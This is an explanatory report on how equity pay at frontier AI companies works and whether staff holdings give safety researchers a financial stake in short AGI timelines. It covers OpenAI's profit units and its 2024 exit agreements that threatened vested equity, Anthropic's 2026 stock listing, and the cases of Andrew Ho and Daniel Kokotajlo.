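# Equity pay at frontier AI companies and its influence on safety researchers' AGI timelines

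## How frontier AI companies pay staff in equity

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or contractual claims on its future value. Technology start-ups have done this for decades. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, many employees have equity worth millions or tens of millions of dollars. Some of them study the dangers of AI and how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The price of their equity depends partly on when investors expect AGI to arrive, which raises the concern that a researcher's financial stake might influence their forecast or what they tell other people about it.

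In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it slightly more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or AI that transforms the economy on a similar scale, arrives. For example, someone might give it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by 2033. Safety staff are company employees whose job is to study, evaluate or reduce the risks of AI systems.

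### One grant, from job offer to cash

Private AI companies usually offer new staff a salary and equity, which at young companies most often takes the form of stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The company sets this price at its estimate of the share's value on the day it grants the option. If the share later rises above the exercise price, the holder can still buy at that price and gain the difference. Suppose a researcher receives options on 100,000 shares at $2.91 each, which was the average exercise price of staff options at Anthropic when it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, according to the registration documents summarised in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

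The researcher cannot use the options immediately, because they vest, or become the employee's own, over time. The usual American vesting schedule lasts four years and has a one-year "cliff". The employee receives nothing for the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant (25,000 options), then about 2,083 options a month until the end of the fourth year. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested options. Competition for researchers has softened these terms. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had since removed it.

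Larger companies tend to grant restricted stock units instead of options. A unit is a promise to deliver one share once the vesting conditions are met, and the employee pays nothing for it. For someone whose options have an old, low exercise price, an option and a unit are worth nearly the same. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, the option in the example is worth $80.09 if exercised that day, and a unit is worth $83. The difference is much larger for a newcomer. An option granted at $80 yields only $3 when the share price is $83, and a 4% fall in the share price eliminates that gain, while a unit loses only 4% of its value.

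Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Staff may even owe tax on stock they cannot sell, which Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, describes as a familiar cause of discontent at companies that stay private for long. Nor can staff simply find their own buyer. Before it listed, Anthropic restricted transfers of its stock and refused to let special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to pool investors' money for one purchase) buy it. Some of these vehicles got round the rule with contracts that passed on the gains without transferring the shares. Such contracts are hard for a company to police, and Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) judged that Anthropic would do little to enforce its warning. But for most employees, the practical way to get cash was a sale that the company had arranged.

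Such a sale is called a tender offer. The company sets a price, a window of several weeks and a limit on how much each person can sell, and brings in investors to buy vested equity from staff who want to sell. In a buyback, the company buys the equity with its own money. Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic took out about $14 billion in this way over five years, according to a count by the news site The Information that Wilson relays. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion.

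After a stock market listing, staff can sell their shares on the open market, but only in stages. Underwriters normally require a lock-up, a period during which insiders may not sell, to keep a flood of shares from pushing down the price. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives the terms for Anthropic's non-founder staff: they may sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. The researcher in the example, if fully vested, could sell 10,000 shares on the first day. At that day's closing price of $97.17, the sale would bring in $942,600 after the exercise price and before tax. At the next day's close of $88.30, it would bring in $853,900. The value of the other 90,000 options would still depend on the share price, and at least half of the original grant would stay locked up until well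 into 2027.

### OpenAI: from capped units to ordinary stock

For years, OpenAI paid its staff in a form of equity that hardly any other company has used. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control that could take outside investment but had capped returns. OpenAI announced a cap of 100 times the investment for the first investors and said it expected lower multiples for later ones, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Employees received profit participation units (PPUs), which were capped claims on the company's future profits and carried no voting rights. Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay offers, described the cap for staff as ten times the value at grant, so $2 million of units could never pay out more than $20 million.

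OpenAI was making losses, so there were no profits to share, and a unit was worth whatever an outside investor would pay for it. Staff could sell only at tender offers run by OpenAI, which chose the timing and set the limits on sales. This gave OpenAI a good deal of power over anyone who needed to sell, including former staff. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had threatened in its exit paperwork to cancel vested units.

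The largest of these sales came in October 2025, when about 600 current and former employees sold units for $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each. The price valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and each seller was limited to $30 million. According to Wilson, OpenAI held at least eight sales in the five years to June 2026, in which employees received more than $9 billion. The October sale therefore accounted for about 70% of all the cash OpenAI's staff had received for their equity. Before it, most of their wealth was in unsold equity.

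On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped profit participation units (PPUs) with ordinary stock. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff in May that the company would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The capped company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints the board, so employees gained little say in how the company is run, but there is no longer a limit on how much they can profit if it succeeds.

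In August 2026 OpenAI followed with a buyback of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In June, Wilson had reported plans for a new tender at the March valuation, which was $730 billion "before new money". The two valuations are consistent with the same price per share, because the larger one includes the roughly $122 billion raised in the March funding round.

Stock makes up an unusually large share of pay at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal, using financial data the company had shown to investors, reported that stock compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000. This figure covers one year's stock pay, valued on the day of the grant. It doesn't include what an employee who joined in 2021 has accumulated since then, so it isn't comparable to the figures for total holdings at Anthropic given below.

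OpenAI has not yet gone public, though Anthropic did in November. It filed draft paperwork in June 2026, as Wilson reported, in the same week that it began planning the new tender. Ken Smythe, who runs a firm that deals in private shares, told The Information that tenders are "just a release valve for liquidity". They ease some of the pressure to go public, but the reasons for doing so remain, mainly the cost of computing.

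### Anthropic's listing and the sums behind the headlines

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement.

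Anthropic employees' financial interest in the company comes from their options, stock units and shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they also get Class E stock, which carries a vote on certain limited matters but no claim on the company's value. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board.

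Cameron took two figures from the registration documents that make it possible to check the press reports. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, at the average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price:

- options: 1.8 billion × ($83.00 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion
- other awards: 1.1 billion × $83.00 ≈ $91 billion
- together: ≈ $235 billion

Fore's figure for the staff's combined wealth is $232 billion, and rounding in the inputs easily accounts for the gap. Dividing $232 billion by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September gives the widely quoted average of $44 million.

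The sum is approximate because it counts unvested awards in full, although some holders will leave before earning them, and excludes shares that staff already own outright. The lock-up terms offer a rough second check. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the final prospectus's section on future sales, which allowed non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, to sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. The number was 316 million in the November 10 draft, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the cap was 10% of everything this group had under lock-up. The whole group therefore had about 3.15 billion shares and awards, worth some $256 billion at $83 a share after subtracting exercise prices. This group includes former staff and consultants,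 whom a current headcount leaves out, so the two estimates agree about as well as could be expected.

Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave a much larger figure of $433 billion, under a headline that presented it as an "overnight" gain for staff. The figure is higher because it includes the founders, at nearly $20 billion each, and uses the first day's closing price instead of the offer price. Adding the founders' holdings of about $139 billion to the $232 billion, then raising the total by 17% to match the closing price, gives roughly $434 billion. Staff did not gain all of this overnight, since Anthropic had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion and much of the wealth already existed on paper. Fore also gave a figure of about $350 billion after the share price had slipped to $88, which looks too low because the same holdings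 would be worth about $392 billion at that price.

Even the sounder average of $44 million is far above what a typical employee holds. Hill, an investment firm that specialises in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. That is barely over half the staff, so the median holding is around $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The other 2,500 employees can hold at most $25 billion between them, or 11% of the total. Early employees account for the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* estimates that people who joined in 2023 have nine-figure stakes and could sell up to $25 million of stock on the first day, which implies a holding of $250 million if they can sell 10%. They may not have received bigger packages than later recruits, because a grant made when the share was worth a dollar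 or two has multiplied many times in value, unlike one made in the summer of 2026.

The number of employees who have passed $100 million is uncertain. In articles four days apart, Fore cites "at least 400", from the broadcaster CNBC, and 598, from Hill. Cameron's figure of 600 is Hill's number rounded, so it adds no independent support. The CNBC and Hill counts both come from outside models that guess how a known total divides among individuals, based on hiring dates and typical grants. The two counts are compatible, since 598 is at least 400, but the gap between them suggests that people outside the company know little about individual holdings.

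Reports of the company's market value at the first day's close conflict more sharply. Cameron gave $1.27 trillion, while the figure in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) is nearly $1.8 trillion. The prospectus settles most of this. MarketWatch found 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares outstanding after the offering, 13.37 billion in all. Fore's valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83, on the other hand, only works with about 18.1 billion shares. Multiplying each price by each count reproduces nearly every number in the press:

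| Moment | Share price | 13.37 billion shares outstanding | About 18.1 billion shares, implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Close, November 20 | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion | $1.60 trillion |

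The right-hand column presumably adds shares that do not exist yet, such as those due on options, stock units and convertible notes. Staff awards account for only 2.9 billion of the 4.7 billion difference. Strictly defined as shares outstanding times price, the company's valuation was $1.30 trillion at the close of its first day. Cameron's article mixes figures from the two columns in one sentence, so it describes the valuation as "cooling" from over $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion on a day when the share price fell 13% from its opening level.

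The timing of sales matters more to staff. Lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those still to be issued. Blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares unlock on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and these include the non-voting Class N stock that strategic partners hold. According to Fore, the next release for staff is the 35% after the annual results, when MarketWatch expects 1.7 billion shares to unlock at once. By the estimate above, current and former employees would own about 1.1 billion of those. Until the annual results, a typical Anthropic employee cannot sell at least nine tenths of their holding, so its value still depends on the share price. Further releases follow each earnings report over the next year.

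### Google DeepMind, and whether safety staff are a special case

Google DeepMind, the third of the leading developers, has no stock of its own. Its staff receive stock units in Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares have traded publicly since 2004, so they can sell soon after vesting without a tender offer. The larger difference is that Alphabet stock is a stake in many businesses, while equity in Anthropic or OpenAI is a stake in a company that does little besides build and sell frontier AI. Advertising brought in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, and the company also owns YouTube, a cloud computing business and a stake in Anthropic.

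None of the three companies publishes pay by team, but indirect evidence suggests that safety staff get the same terms as everyone else. Anthropic's lock-up rules distinguish founders, staff and outside investors, but do not distinguish between kinds of employee. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its work on catastrophic risks, offering a salary of $555,000 plus equity. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes Anthropic's founders as working under a principle of "internal pay parity". They include Chris Olah, known for research into what happens inside neural networks. His stake, before the 80% that each founder has pledged to give away, is about as large as the chief executive's.

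Staff on equal terms can still hold very different stakes, because so much depends on when they were hired. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 very probably holds many times more than an engineer who joined this year, and long-serving safety staff could easily be richer than the company's average employee. Nobody has published figures that would show whether they are. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board is the only body there that the company's founding documents deliberately keep free of such stakes. The trust's members are not employees and are required to be "financially disinterested".

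## When company equity is a bet on AGI arriving soon

A researcher with $2 million of company stock gains whenever the share price rises, whatever the cause. The stock is a bet on AGI arriving soon only if investors would pay more for it when they think near-term AGI is more likely. The holding's exposure is how much its value changes when investors' estimate of the probability of near-term AGI changes.

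### Calculating exposure

Let a holding be worth

V = p × A + (1 − p) × N

where p is the probability that investors give to AGI arriving by some date, such as the end of 2030, A is the holding's value if AGI comes by then, and N is its value if AGI does not. Both values are in today's money, after investors have allowed for waiting and for risk. Take A = $5 million, N = $1 million and p = 0.25:

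V = 0.25 × $5 million + 0.75 × $1 million = $2 million

If p rises to 0.35, V rises to $2.4 million and the holder is $400,000 richer. Each percentage point added to p raises V by 1% of the gap between A and N, or $40,000 here. A $2 million stake in a company that would be worth the same with or without AGI has no exposure to p. Alphabet stock is probably in between, because much of the company's revenue comes from advertising.

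Recently granted options have far more exposure per dollar than shares do. If a share is worth $83, a 20% rise like the one in the example would increase the gain on an option with an exercise price of $80 from $3 to $19.60.

The formula does not include the holder's own timeline. Suppose two researchers each hold stock with a market value of $2 million, and one privately gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance while the other gives it 5%. By their own estimates, the first researcher's stock is worth $3.4 million and the second's is worth $1.2 million, so the first has a reason to keep it and the second has a reason to sell. But neither gets richer by changing their mind, because their private beliefs do not affect the price.

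Public statements might move p, though rarely by much. A statement that raised p by a hundredth of a percentage point would earn the speaker in the example $400. If the $232 billion that Anthropic's employees held at the listing price had the same proportions as the example, the same rise would add about $46 million to it, or nearly $8,800 per employee. A founder with a $20 billion stake would gain $4 million. An ordinary researcher acting alone therefore has almost no financial reason to talk up short timelines, but founders and the staff as a group have a substantial one.

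These calculations use invented inputs because nobody can observe p, A or N directly. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish raised this problem about the chipmaker Nvidia. There is no AGI-free Nvidia to compare it with, so nobody can tell from its market value alone how much of the price comes from hopes of an AI boom. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AGI. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. In the example, p would have to jump from 0.25 to 0.335 to produce that gain by itself. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the gain was roughly average for an American listing and reflected the banks' financial engineering more than demand for AI.

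There is better evidence that investors respond to news about AGI at all. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose bonds because a share price mixes expected profits with how much investors value future money, whereas a bond's payments are fixed. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with the median AGI forecast moving earlier on Metaculus, a crowd forecasting site. Investors do seem to have been paying attention to the pace of AI progress, but it is hard to say what they had concluded, because the falls fit several explanations, including lower expected growth in consumption and a smaller chance of an extreme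 outcome.

### Revenue, expectations and AGI itself

A share in a frontier AI company can be a bet on the company's revenue, on what investors will expect by the time the holder sells, or on AGI itself. People often treat these as the same bet, but one can pay off when another doesn't.

Analysts mostly discuss revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reported that Wall Street was pricing Anthropic on its likely revenue two years ahead. The company projected $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, up from a current annual rate of $47 billion. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about 24 times the current rate and about six times the projection. Anthropic could conceivably meet that projection by selling coding agents and office tools that fall well short of AGI, or miss it even as AI improves quickly if competitors cut their prices. ION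 Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) listed open-source models and a coming price war among the threats to the revenue forecast.

At Anthropic, betting on revenue is hard to separate from betting on AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. If so, investors who buy shares because of the company's expected 2028 revenue are also betting on recursive self-improvement, which is a large part of what many people mean by AGI.

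Expectations matter because most staff will sell long before anyone knows how the AGI bet turned out. Mowshowitz also notes that the company will pay no dividends, so employees can get cash from their shares only by selling them. Suppose an Anthropic researcher's median date for AGI is 2033, and the researcher sells everything in 2027 as the lock-up releases allow. The proceeds will depend on how optimistic buyers are that year, regardless of whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2050.

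Boulder Ventures' *What If OpenAI Craters?* (2026) gives an example from the internet boom. The venture capital firm's partners received freely tradable shares in Cisco, which makes networking equipment, on May 9, 2000, and promptly sold all of their own at $64, down from a peak of $80 in March. By October 2002 the price was $8. Cisco remained a successful company and the internet became as important as its enthusiasts had hoped, yet the shares were worth only $130 in June 2026, about twice the partners' sale price 26 years earlier. Someone who was right about the internet but whose shares became tradable in October 2002, and who needed the money then, would have received an eighth as much per share as the partners did.

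The forum essay *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that nobody can profit from expecting AGI if AGI makes money worthless. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. For example, a machine might pay out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. If money is useless by then, whoever owns the machine on the last day gets nothing of value. That person therefore shouldn't buy it from the previous owner, who shouldn't have bought it either, and so on back to the present. Anyone who buys it today is hoping to resell it to someone who hasn't followed this reasoning.

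The essay was about interest rates, and its author had granted for the sake of argument that money would hardly matter after AGI. That premise is too strong for shares. A commenter pointed out that people who foresaw rising expectations had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if AGI eventually kills or expropriates every investor, expectations can keep rising and early holders can keep selling at a profit, as long as buyers in the meantime think ownership might still count. The author agreed that the analysis changes if savings keep some value. So a researcher who expects a catastrophe can still have a valuable holding, provided they sell it to someone more hopeful.

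### Would AGI make shareholders rich?

For anyone who keeps their shares, and for investors who buy from those who sell, A depends on how AGI would affect shareholders. If A is below N, exposure is negative and news of imminent AGI should lower the price. The table reworks the example under different assumptions, with N fixed at $1 million and p starting at 0.25. The alternative figures are illustrations, not estimates.

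| What investors expect if AGI arrives | A | V | Change in V if p rises to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders keep the gains | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 | +$400,000 |
| 25% chance of human extinction, otherwise as above | $3,750,000 | $1,687,500 | +$275,000 |
| A profit cap limits the holding to $3 million | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 | +$200,000 |
| The government buys the company at its earlier share price | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | none |
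| The government pays half the earlier share price | $429,000 | $857,000 | −$69,000 |
| Competition removes most of the profit | $500,000 | $875,000 | −$50,000 |

Chow and colleagues consider extinction the most important objection, because stocks become worthless if AI that is not aligned with human interests wipes out humanity. But the chance of extinction from near-term AGI would have to exceed 80% before A fell below N and the bet reversed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The table applies the upper figure to near-term AGI, and exposure falls by less than a third. A smaller disaster could also ruin shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and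 that the company could have to bear much of the remaining cost.

Expropriation can undermine the bet even if the government compensates shareholders. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property, including company stock, if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2, which the government takes for $200 million. Suppose investors expect the government to seize the company once AGI arrives and pay the price at which the shares traded beforehand. Then A equals V, and substituting V for A in the formula gives V = N. The holding is worth $1 million whatever the value of p, because the owners receive none of the gains from AGI. Porcaro argues that the government might be able to pay much less than Anthropic's market value, in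 which case AGI would leave shareholders worse off.

Nobody knows how likely a seizure is. Chow and colleagues find it extremely plausible that a state would at least attempt one if a private company developed truly transformative AI. Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, which also describes a continuing legal fight with the Pentagon. But governments might have reasons not to seize a company. The commenter who defended betting on AI stocks suggested that a coalition of governments trying to build AGI would want private investors to supply computing power and talent, which would give it a reason to promise them a return and keep the promise.

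OpenAI used to cap payouts on staff units at ten times their value when granted. If the holding in the example consisted of units granted at $300,000, it could never pay more than $3 million, and each percentage point of p would be worth $20,000 instead of $40,000. Replacing those units with ordinary stock in October 2025 would therefore have doubled the holder's exposure, assuming the stock would be worth $5 million with AGI.

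OpenAI's reason for dropping the cap suggests that uncapped equity might be worth less than it once seemed. Sam Altman's letter, quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, said the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". A cap matters most when one company might capture enormous profits. If many companies have AGI, competition may erode those profits and pass most of the benefit to customers. *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* raises this possibility for OpenAI, citing its high running costs and the risk that AI models become a commodity that customers buy from the cheapest seller. Of all the objections, this one seems the most likely to matter while staff still own their shares, because competition can shrink profits well before AGI arrives.

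Anthropic has never had a profit cap like OpenAI's, but it is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, allows its directors to give up profit after AGI, though no one knows how much they would give up.

AGI might also lower share prices by raising interest rates. Chow and colleagues explain in a companion essay that people who expect to be either dead or very rich have less reason to save. When people save less, interest rates rise and investors discount future profits more heavily. A company with a steady annual profit is worth roughly that profit divided by the interest rate. If AGI doubled the profit from $4 billion to $8 billion but raised the interest rate from 4% to 10%, the company's value would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion. So far the evidence is against a rise in rates, since Andrews and Farboodi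 found that yields fell around model releases. Even if higher rates lowered share prices in general, AI companies could still gain relative to other companies. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* made this point about chipmakers, noting that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in under a year.

### What money would be worth afterwards

For years OpenAI told investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning was in the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, and also on OpenAI's website, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. *Our structure*, OpenAI's page on its structure since October 2025, does not include it.

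To apply the warning to the example, suppose that a researcher intends to keep the shares, puts the chance of extinction at 25%, expects governments to take half of the gains, and thinks that a dollar after AGI will be half as useful as a dollar now. None of these three assumptions is extreme, but together they make A worth $5 million × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about $940,000, to this researcher. That is slightly less than N, so the shares are no longer a bet on AGI for them. But if other investors are more optimistic, the market price still rises with p, and the researcher can profit from short timelines by selling early.

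Money might also matter more after AGI, at least for a while. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will take away their incomes and who buy AI stocks as insurance. (Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents derive the results and write most of the paper.) In the main example, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but leaves the typical household with 25% less to spend, while AI companies' share of all dividends grows. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. If a fifth of these leaps end in extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The size of the premium on AI stocks depends on assumed parameters, but the reasoning also applies to AI researchers. AI that can do most economically valuable work could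 replace them too, and their equity would pay off just as they lost their salaries.

Donors have a different reason to want money if AGI comes soon. Another commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay argued that people who want to influence how AI develops would find money most useful if timelines are short, so they should be willing to overpay for AI stocks. This may apply to safety staff who plan to give away much of their wealth. Equity that pays out if AGI comes soon might be worth more to them than its market price.

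### Andrew Ho's shares

People with equity do not always talk up their company. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in late July 2026 after eight months. The next morning he posted on X that the frontier AI companies were overvalued, and advised his former colleagues to sell their shares at tender offers if they were eligible. He thought it "somewhat implausible" that OpenAI's valuation would double after a stock market listing, but plausible that it would fall by half.

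Ho had about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he described as a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not legally sell any until after the listing and the lock-up. He could not know when that would be, because OpenAI had not yet decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Ho feared that the company's valuation might halve, which would reduce the value of his shares by about $350,000.

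Ho's argument was mainly about revenue. Each new generation of models costs more to train, and cheaper competitors such as the Chinese company Moonshot can catch up for a fraction of the cost by training their models on the outputs of better ones. Ho expected revenue to grow with each model, but not necessarily fast enough to cover the companies' debts, and he thought a small miscalculation could bankrupt a company. He saw the chipmakers Nvidia and Micron as the clear winners because they sell to all the competing companies.

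Ho said most investors and colleagues were less worried because they believed recursive self-improvement was close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently argued that it could make computing power ten times as expensive and let the AI companies earn ten times as much. Ho doubted that self-improvement was close. He thought models had improved fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as writing mathematical proofs and programs. But research depends on "research taste", the ability to propose good experiments and recognise which results matter, and Ho thought models were still poor at this.

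None of this shows when Ho expected AGI. He expected demand for running AI models to rise dramatically, and he considered the boom in data centres necessary. AI could also learn to do most economically valuable work without first learning to improve itself. In the formula's terms, he clearly thought investors overestimated the company's value both if AGI came soon and if it didn't. He probably thought their p was too high as well, but he could have considered the company overpriced without believing that.

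Ho was speaking against his financial interest as a shareholder, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said. But the posts can't have cost him much. Even if they had lowered OpenAI's valuation by 0.1%, he would have lost $700. His statements also suited his new business. He was starting a company to sell frontier AI companies training data for the judgement-heavy work that, in his view, their models could not yet do. If he was right, his product would be valuable. He may well have founded the company because he already believed the models had these weaknesses.

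Ho had also already left OpenAI, and Roytburg does not describe him as a safety researcher, so his case is little evidence of what current safety staff feel free to say. Ho suspected that most of his former colleagues don't dwell on what their shares will be worth. Any who did, and who agreed with him, soon had a chance to sell in OpenAI's $7 billion buyback in August, though Ho said he could not sell his own.

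## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

In 2026 Andrew Ho publicly called OpenAI overvalued while he still owned its shares. Someone who did this in early 2024 would have risked their whole holding. At that time OpenAI told departing staff that they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a contract that banned them from ever criticising the company and from telling people about the contract. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, which Vox published on May 17, 2024. Five days later Vox published a second report by Piper, along with many of the documents.

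### The papers staff signed on joining and leaving

OpenAI's staff held their profit participation units through holding companies called Aestas, and accepted those companies' rules when they joined. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, and backdate the cancellation to the day they left.

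In a general release, which is a common document, a departing employee gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, usually in return for severance pay. A recruit who noticed the rule could reasonably have expected to sign one. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide later what else to put in it.

Staff found out what else it contained when they resigned. The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave them began with a letter repeating the 60-day condition. The release itself followed, in 25 numbered paragraphs. These five did most of the work:

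- Paragraph 1 let the leaver keep their vested units. They received nothing else in return for signing.
- Paragraph 10 required them to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell only their lawyer, their tax adviser and their immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people talked.
- Paragraph 11 allowed OpenAI to take the equity back, and recover its legal costs, if it could establish that the leaver had broken the agreement.
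- Paragraph 14 was a non-disparagement clause, a term that forbids a person to criticise the company. It covered OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as OpenAI itself, and it had no end date.
- Paragraph 24 made the release void unless the leaver signed it within seven days.

Defamation law generally covers only false statements, but the non-disparagement clause also covered "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements, which can be true. A former safety researcher who published accurate evidence that OpenAI had rushed its testing might have breached it. The clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which left some room to dispute a breach, but a person with millions of dollars at stake might not want to take that risk.

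The agreements still let former staff file complaints with government agencies, give them information and obey court orders. Former staff could also use their rights under federal labour law, which protects workers who act together over their working conditions. But they gave up any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf.

Piper reported that the secrecy clause barred former employees from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who signed couldn't explain their silence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or weren't allowed to make any.

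Companies often pay departing staff extra money to sign a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI instead told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also pressured departing employees who hesitated to sign. The holding company's rules gave them 60 days, but the release gave them seven, which was little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long contract. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative said that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book".

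### The power to block a sale

One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat, that he would be ineligible for future tender offers if he didn't sign.

OpenAI had a firmer basis for threatening to shut people out of tenders. Staff had no other way to sell their units without its consent, and the 2023 agreement let the holding company's manager, another OpenAI company, decide who could take part. The agreement's first page also warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. Anyone OpenAI shut out would therefore keep their units but might never get any money from them. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

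The agreement contained two further powers. One allowed OpenAI to wipe out the vested equity of people it removed from the holding company on certain grounds. Vox described this power as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed, which is somewhat broader than the published text. But one of the grounds was that OpenAI had decided, in good faith, that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and a company could easily say that about a prominent critic.

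OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for the "fair market value" of their units. This worried some former staff, who had told the tax authorities that their grants had a fair market value of $0. They asked whether OpenAI could use the same figure to take the units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never required anyone to sell at $0, which didn't quite rule out doing so in the future.

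### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He understood from the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity if he did not sign within 60 days. After thinking hard about it, he and his wife decided that they valued his freedom to speak more than the money. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

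Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Time put its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with about $350,000.

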